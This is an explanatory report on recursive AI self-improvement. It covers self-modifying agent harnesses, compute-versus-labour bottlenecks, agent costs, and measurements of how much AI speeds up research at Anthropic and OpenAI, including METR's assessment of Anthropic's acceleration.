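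#### Clearer results from other systems

The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite that procedure too. The researchers developed agents on paper reviewing and robot training, then froze the part that makes improvements (the improver) and gave it 50 attempts at the unfamiliar job of building a program to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. It raised accuracy on the test problems from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver typically made no progress. Transferring only the improver produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that solves tasks. The improver had therefore learned something that applied beyond its original tasks, probably because it had started keeping score histories and notes on earlier attempts.

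The first grading program scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, so that zero exaggerates the gain. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves, agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

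*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares five rounds of improvement with and without rewriting the improver. Starting from the same system with the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and a rewritten one added 7.2. Total gains over the five rounds were 20.7 points without rewriting and 26.2 with it. But even with rewriting, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth. If gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total would level off at about 28 points, compared with about 21.5 for the original improver.

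An improver can therefore get better while progress slows down. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion for recursive gain: the new system must be able to make an equally large further improvement with less work than the system that produced it needed, or a larger one with the same work. The work can't keep falling forever. If an improvement takes ten steps, that number can fall at most nine times, so a longer series of recursive gains has to include larger improvements.

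SpecRSI, which *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) introduced in October, kept improving for longer. It trains its improver on records of completed searches. By round 20, the total gain was 42.1 points when the improver kept learning and 21.2 when it was frozen. The advantage was smaller in a test where both improvers started from the same agent, with the updated one gaining 6.9 points and the original 5.7. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cautions that training costs were unequal in some of SpecRSI's other comparisons.

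These systems were compared with weaker baselines than AIDE-47 was. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple improver, whereas AIDE-47 was compared with an agent that engineers had refined for two years. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports an inconclusive result, like that of AIDE², for a simulated robot agent. The agent improved across tasks, but the benefit of changing its own method of improvement couldn't be distinguished from the variation between runs.

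### What a better harness can and cannot do

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code and prompts | The model, the tasks and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the benchmarks, the choice of parents and the rules of the archive |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for proposing changes | The model, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
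| AIDE² | The inner agent's prompts, search policy and memory | The models, the outer agent, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting rewrites |

None of these systems changed a model's weights, but a better harness can substantially improve a model's results. With $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench using AIDE-85, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 using AIDE-0. On MLE-bench, however, AIDE-85 made no clear difference to Fable's results. Some harness gains carry over to new models. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%. Other gains disappear when the model improves, as they did in the earlier comparison of DeepSeek models.

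Searching for a better harness also costs money that an agent could spend on the task itself. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic harness evolution, given the same feedback and computing budget, did not consistently beat simple methods that use more computation on each problem. AIDE² gives every inner agent the same budget per task, but that budget excludes the eight days spent finding AIDE-85. The search is worth its cost only if people use the resulting agent enough.

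The evaluator can also limit progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure. A team there has developed a method meant to get past this point by letting the evaluator change. But this makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may only mean that the test has become easier.

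If an agent could also retrain its underlying model, it could add knowledge and skills that no harness can supply. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves this out because of the computing it would require. Agents can already post-train other models, but in RSI Arena the models they trained did none of the later research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes software called RSI-Env that passes on the model, the harness and the state of the research to the next generation. Most such infrastructure still serves a single system or a fixed goal.

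*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. SpecRSI's results, which came out a few weeks later, strengthen the case that improvers can improve but don't overturn the survey's conclusion about acceleration. SpecRSI's average gain stayed above zero in every round from the second to the twentieth, but acceleration would require the gains to grow.

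## Many copies working at once, and the limits set by computing power

A laboratory can get more research done by running more copies of its agents, even without improving them. A trained model is a file, so running another copy requires only more chips. Each copy can work 168 hours a week, about four times a person's working week. It may also think faster than a person, and it can read the other copies' results as soon as they come in. Research done this way is called high-throughput research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

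### More workers and faster workers

Ten copies of an agent can do ten unrelated jobs in the time one copy takes to do one, but they help much less with a job whose steps depend on one another. Suppose answering a question takes ten one-day experiments, and each result decides which of two experiments comes next. One agent needs ten days. Extra copies can save time only by running experiments before anyone knows whether they will be needed. To finish in one day, the laboratory would have to run all 1,023 experiments that might come up (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), and it would use only ten of the results.

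Faster agents shorten every thinking step, even when the steps must happen in order. They wouldn't help in this example, because the experiments take up all the time. A few fast agents also need more compute than many slower ones doing the same amount of work. A server can use each read of the model's parameters for many agents at once, but it loses most of that saving if it runs a single agent as fast as possible.

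Copies also repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter λ, which makes the rate of progress proportional to

$$R^{\lambda}$$

where R is the amount of research effort. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives ten times the progress. If λ is 0.8, it gives about forty times. Copies of one model may overlap more than human colleagues would, because they tend to have the same ideas. In the weak-to-strong project, most agents soon converged on a few approaches unless people gave them different starting points. Sharing results prevents some repetition, but it can also draw every agent towards whichever idea is currently ahead.

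### Waiting for people and training runs

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a training run, applies to research projects too. If agents speed up 80% of a project tenfold and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

Even if the agents did their 80% instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

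A ten-day project might consist of eight days of reading, coding and analysis, one day of waiting for a training run, and one day of human review. Agents that do the reading, coding and analysis ten times as fast would shorten the project to 2.8 days. Making them another ten times faster would save only about 0.7 days more. Halving the review time would save 0.5 days and might be much easier.

The fivefold limit applies to a single project. If the laboratory runs many projects side by side, the reviewer can approve one a day. If the cluster can also finish one training run a day, the laboratory completes a project every day instead of every ten days, a tenfold increase in output, although each project still takes at least two days. Beyond that point, adding agents only lengthens the queue for training runs and review.

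In practice, human involvement still slows the work considerably. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Hyperdimensional's essay points to a less obvious delay, which is that somebody has to divide the compute between competing lines of research. This involves bureaucracy and office politics, and the essay considers it much harder to automate than coding.

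### Labour and compute in one formula

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed. But a researcher who is short of compute can often plan more carefully and run fewer experiments, so labour can partly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs:

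$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute (the computing power available for testing ideas), L is labour by people or agents, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

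If the inputs are complements, extra labour eventually stops helping. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour multiplies output by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
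| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

A modest change in the elasticity raises the ceiling on output from 2 times to 32 times. But reaching even half of the higher ceiling, 16 times the output, would take almost 14,000 times the labour.

If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, the two ceilings fall to 1.5 and 7.6. One third may be more realistic, because a 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

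### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. In that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of their spending rose, which happens when two inputs are substitutes. This version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58.

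In the second version of the estimate, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to labour, as they would if labour could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

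The two versions give different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same for every company and year, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second version's estimate could be far off.

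Another difficulty is that labour and computing power have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two to three times a year in staff at leading laboratories and 3.3 times a year in the world's stock of AI chips. Companies have never had a hundred times the labour with the same chips, so their past choices are weak evidence about that situation.

Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI labour to make the experiment less expensive. Its simplest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

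Without a good estimate, people compare AI research with other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which notes that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy and gives an example from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. This is some reason to expect a low elasticity in AI research too, but AI researchers can redesign an experiment to use less compute, and few workers in other industries can change their equipment needs so freely.

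OpenAI's records give some evidence of how scarce compute is. In August 2026 the company put security restrictions on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other models' training onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other runs waiting. The figures don't show how valuable those runs were, and researchers with idle chips will usually find something to run. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but by then OpenAI had much more compute as well as better agents.

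### Advances that appear only at scale

Small experiments save compute, and they work well if an idea helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important past advances did not help both equally. The paper measured each advance by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance.

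An earlier estimate put the combined multiplier for all advances between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without several of the best-known advances, and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. The advances also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

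The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from the switch to early Transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, multiplies that gain by 3.7. Smaller advances bring the total to about 3,360-fold, and the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

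A multiplier grows like this when the new design has a steeper scaling curve. The part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$, where C is training compute. If a new design raises the exponent from α to α′, its multiplier is proportional to

$$C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

If the exponent rises from 0.08 to 0.10, the multiplier grows about 3.2-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. An idea with a multiplier of 1.1 in a small test would reach 3.5 with a hundred times the compute and 11 with ten thousand times. A laboratory that used the small test to compare this idea with one whose multiplier is always 1.3 would choose the wrong one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some advances might even look harmful at small scale.

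The study's largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The two changes would still explain most of the gains if the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured. However, the study ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning, which may follow a different pattern.

Economists have since begun to build the result into their models. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has mostly favoured large scales, and contrast two ways in which capability C could depend on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

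$$C = A\,T \qquad\text{or}\qquad C = \min(A, T)\,T$$

In the first, doubling A always doubles capability, which is the usual assumption. In the second, which they offer as an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, so a laboratory would need more training compute before it could benefit from further ideas. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether developers with small budgets can catch up. It treats scale-dependent progress as a rise in the scaling exponent and finds that this does not change its conclusions.

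For a leading company, the harder problem is probably finding such advances. It already trains models at a scale where they help, but it can recognise them only by running larger tests, and a shortage of compute for experiments limits how many of those it can run.

### Getting more from the same chips

The case against a hard compute limit is that better researchers need less compute for each thing they learn. They can choose experiments more carefully, as the stronger models did in Prime Intellect's speedrun trial, or look for faults in code and data before rerunning anything, as the agents in *No Second Run* did.

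Smaller tests could save far more compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a laboratory that can predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size test. They assume this ability to extrapolate stays constant. If AI systems extrapolated better than human researchers, each chip would produce more useful evidence, and the low elasticity would matter less. Testing an idea at three or four small sizes and comparing the slopes would catch some of the scale-dependent advances that a single small test misses, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did for the Transformer.

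A laboratory could also simulate some experiments instead of running them. A model trained on the records of earlier runs could predict how a new one will turn out, so the laboratory would run only the experiments whose results are hard to predict. These predictions are least reliable for ideas unlike anything in the records, which may include the most valuable ones.

Faster kernels speed up experiments directly. But Whitfill and Wu point out that software advances help the largest training runs as much as they help experiments. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model, and its experiments have to scale up with that model, it can't run any more experiments than before.

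These savings multiply. Suppose better kernels make experiments 1.66 times as fast, better choices halve the number needed, and stopping hopeless runs early saves another third of the compute. The same chips then do about five times as much work. In the production function this counts as five times the compute, so at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 10. Output still has a ceiling, but labour can raise it for as long as researchers keep finding such savings.

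### How many agents a laboratory could run

Every chip that runs an agent is one fewer for experiments. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays (24.8 hours) for every human workday, which is roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher.

The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Average use was therefore at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour. The true average is probably higher, because some people use far more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. The agents that worked on the ten alignment failures cost much less, about $4 an hour.

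Hyperdimensional predicts that each leading laboratory will soon have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newer chips. If a laboratory used 200,000 chips for research, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $600,000 an hour.

| Cost of an agent-hour | Agents on 10% of the chips | Agents on half the chips | Chips needed for 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 133,000 |
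| $38 | 1,600 | 7,900 | 1.27 million |

Customer prices include a profit margin, so the company's costs are lower. If its costs were half of what customers pay, the same chips could run twice as many agents. Even then, a hundred thousand of the more expensive agents would need over three times the cluster's computing power.

At $38 an hour, an agent that works around the clock costs as much per day as about 300 chip-hours of compute, roughly what the ZGCM team used for one of its small attention experiments. At $4 an hour, the agent takes nine days to cost that much. An agent is worth running if it contributes more in that time than another such experiment would.

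With 100,000 of the $4 agents, only 67,000 chips would be left for experiments, or two for every three agents. Most agents would have to do work that needs few chips, such as writing code, checking results and planning. With 15,000 agents, there would be 12 chips per agent.

Laboratories are quickly increasing the number of agents they run. Median coding-agent use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the more recent growth among its researchers. That pace can't last long without more chips or agents that need less computing power. If agents used 5% of a fixed research cluster and their use doubled every month, they would take up the whole cluster in less than five months.

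No laboratory has published what share of its research spending goes to running agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite only OpenAI's statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it started below 1%.

The best division of the chips depends on the elasticity again. With equal weights, and with agents doing all the labour, research output is highest when

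$$\frac{\text{compute for agents}}{\text{compute for experiments}} = a^{\sigma - 1}$$

where a is the amount of research labour that one unit of compute provides. Suppose agents become four times as productive for the same compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the laboratory should halve this ratio, because it now has more labour than its experiments can keep busy. At an elasticity of 2, it should quadruple the ratio.

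OpenAI's 100-fold increase is not clear evidence of a high elasticity, because agents were taking over work from people during those months, and the formula counts both as labour. The share will be more informative once agents do nearly all the work. If it then falls as agents improve, the laboratory is short of experiments. If it keeps rising, the agents are finding ways to make progress with fewer experiments.

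## How much AI already speeds up AI companies' research

A company that runs many AI agents doesn't necessarily improve its models any faster. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure AI's effect by counting lines of code, surveying staff, timing programmers with and without AI, recording who leads each task, and tracking how quickly new models improve. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a twelvefold speed-up. Some of the spread is because AI systems improved between the studies, but the studies also measured different things.

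Measures of how much AI speeds up research can differ widely, as a hypothetical research team illustrates. In 2024, the team merges 1,000 lines of code and finishes one experiment a week. Two years later, with the same chips, it merges 8,000 lines a week, 7,000 of them written by AI. Its members feel they work three times as fast. But much of the new code is for tools and clean-up they would previously have skipped, and people still have to read the results, so the team finishes only two experiments a week. The second experiment usually tests a weaker idea, and the team's models improve only 1.3 times as fast as before.

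The team could truthfully report that AI writes 88% of its code, or that the team has become eight, three, two or 1.3 times as fast. The factor of two is its labour uplift, meaning how many times as much work researchers get done with AI, given the same computing power. The factor of 1.3 is its overall acceleration, meaning how many times as fast AI capabilities improve as they did before AI contributed much to the research.

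### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the company's records miss some of Claude's contributions and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

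The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. An engineer might spend a day working out which ten lines to change and then have Claude type them, and all ten would count as AI-written. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it will barely move from now on even if agents get much better.

The amount of code per engineer has no upper limit. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes little effort, people commission more of it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work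 would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of labour exaggerates their value.

Kwa (2026), in an analysis that others at METR dispute, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a labour uplift of more than two, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple version of this kind of calculation assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and other work as before, and that a 1% increase in code raises their total output by s%, where s is the share of their time that coding takes. Then

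$$\text{labour uplift} = 8^{s}$$

The uplift is 2.8 if coding takes half their time and 2 if it takes a third. These figures assume that agents write code as concisely as people do. If agents use two lines where a person would use one, the real increase in code is fourfold rather than eightfold, and the uplift falls to 2 and 1.6 respectively.

Human review of the extra code became a new bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai.

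Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results are good evidence that the models have improved. However, the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs.

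### Staff surveys and controlled trials

Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up avoids having to judge what a line of code is worth. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

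A factor of four is ambiguous here. On one literal reading, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers an effect that large very unlikely. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding and now codes four times as fast could easily answer "four" but be only 1.6 times as productive.

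The best-known reason to distrust such answers is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them take 19% longer, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

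This means that on a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a developer took 119 minutes with it but afterwards believed it had cut the time to 80. The developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would be about 2.7-fold. AI no longer slows developers down as it did in the trial, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error, since the trial involved different people, older tools and agents that worked much less independently.

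In February 2026 METR published newer data suggesting that AI was speeding developers up. But many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the experiment, which could hide some of the speed-up. Suppose AI makes a developer three times as fast at half of their tasks and no faster at the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will find no effect. METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but it could no longer measure the amount reliably this way. As agents improve, trials that require people to work without them become harder to run and less like normal work.

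In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Looking back, participants estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, which rules out careless responses but not a shared bias. The March 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the trial from the same period, and METR staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower answers.

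#### Surveys as evidence of safety

These weaknesses matter more when a company relies on a survey to show that its models are safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how staff used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and its framing may have influenced the answers. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Much of the report's evidence was also not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

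Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview also cited a staff survey. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, one of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The others pointed to its weaknesses in managing ambiguous tasks, understanding the company's priorities and checking its work. The survey can show what staff find lacking in the model, but with so few respondents, two or three different answers would change the results considerably.

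### Who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is led by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish this figure and others on how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each category on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

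As of August, Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. The share was below 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

This is a very fast change, but Claude rated its own part in the work, and if it overrates that part, the figure is too high. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, the company would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect depends mostly on how much time AI saves on the tasks that people still lead, which the index doesn't measure.

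Another Anthropic test shows why people still lead most tasks. The company selected 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, so an agent that always replaced the researcher's judgement would introduce some mistakes while fixing others.

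#### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI uses job titles to describe its progress. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines for an AI research intern (September 2026) and an AI researcher (March 2028). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first deadline.

OpenAI requires an AI intern to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days. It doesn't specify a success rate or what share of tasks the intern must handle, and it used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. An agent that finishes one in five such tasks could arguably qualify. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision, but it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less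 human input. OpenAI hasn't published a test for that goal either.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports figures from the announcement on how much OpenAI uses its agents. In June, the agents' total working time was still below that of the human staff, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as high. The ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, but as eWeek points out, it doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. If four agents spend a day on the same bug and one of them fixes it, OpenAI records four agent-workdays.

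OpenAI sorted agent activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August, agents took on more work in all six, especially writing code and running experiments, but they rarely did high-level planning. They also took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, whose help channels became less active. OpenAI's agents are therefore taking on the same kinds of work as Anthropic's, and people at both companies still decide what the research is for.

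### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these measures cover the work that goes into AI research. METR studied the results of that work by asking whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. METR relied on Anthropic's records of its unreleased models and did not test them itself.

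#### Measuring the pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models are evaluated on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. The index combines many benchmarks by placing them and the models on one scale, which researchers can use to measure how quickly the best models improve. METR compared the growth in these scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

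| Basis | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's progress was estimated at 1.9 times its earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. To say that progress has doubled, METR has to know that a step between two hard tests is as big as a step between two easy ones, and the data don't show whether it is. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data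 about equally well. Models are also nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard questions to tell the newest ones apart.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a less reliable measure of capability. METR's time horizons now double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, which suggests an acceleration closer to twofold, but this comparison uses an older baseline.

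Unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. With only the public models, the data also fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic has since built stronger models for its own use, including Model 2, which it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that these internal models keep to the faster trend. Anthropic's recent estimates of the acceleration had already risen from at least 1.5 times to about 1.7 times. Some close observers had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

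#### How much of it is due to AI

A faster pace could have many causes. Anthropic had already found in its spring assessment of Mythos Preview that the company's index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, and it attributed the faster rise to advances by human researchers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same share means AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

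The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them personally about twelve times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Both accounts can be true, since new staff with good agents can test more ideas than either could alone, but that makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring.

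For now, AI contributes mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

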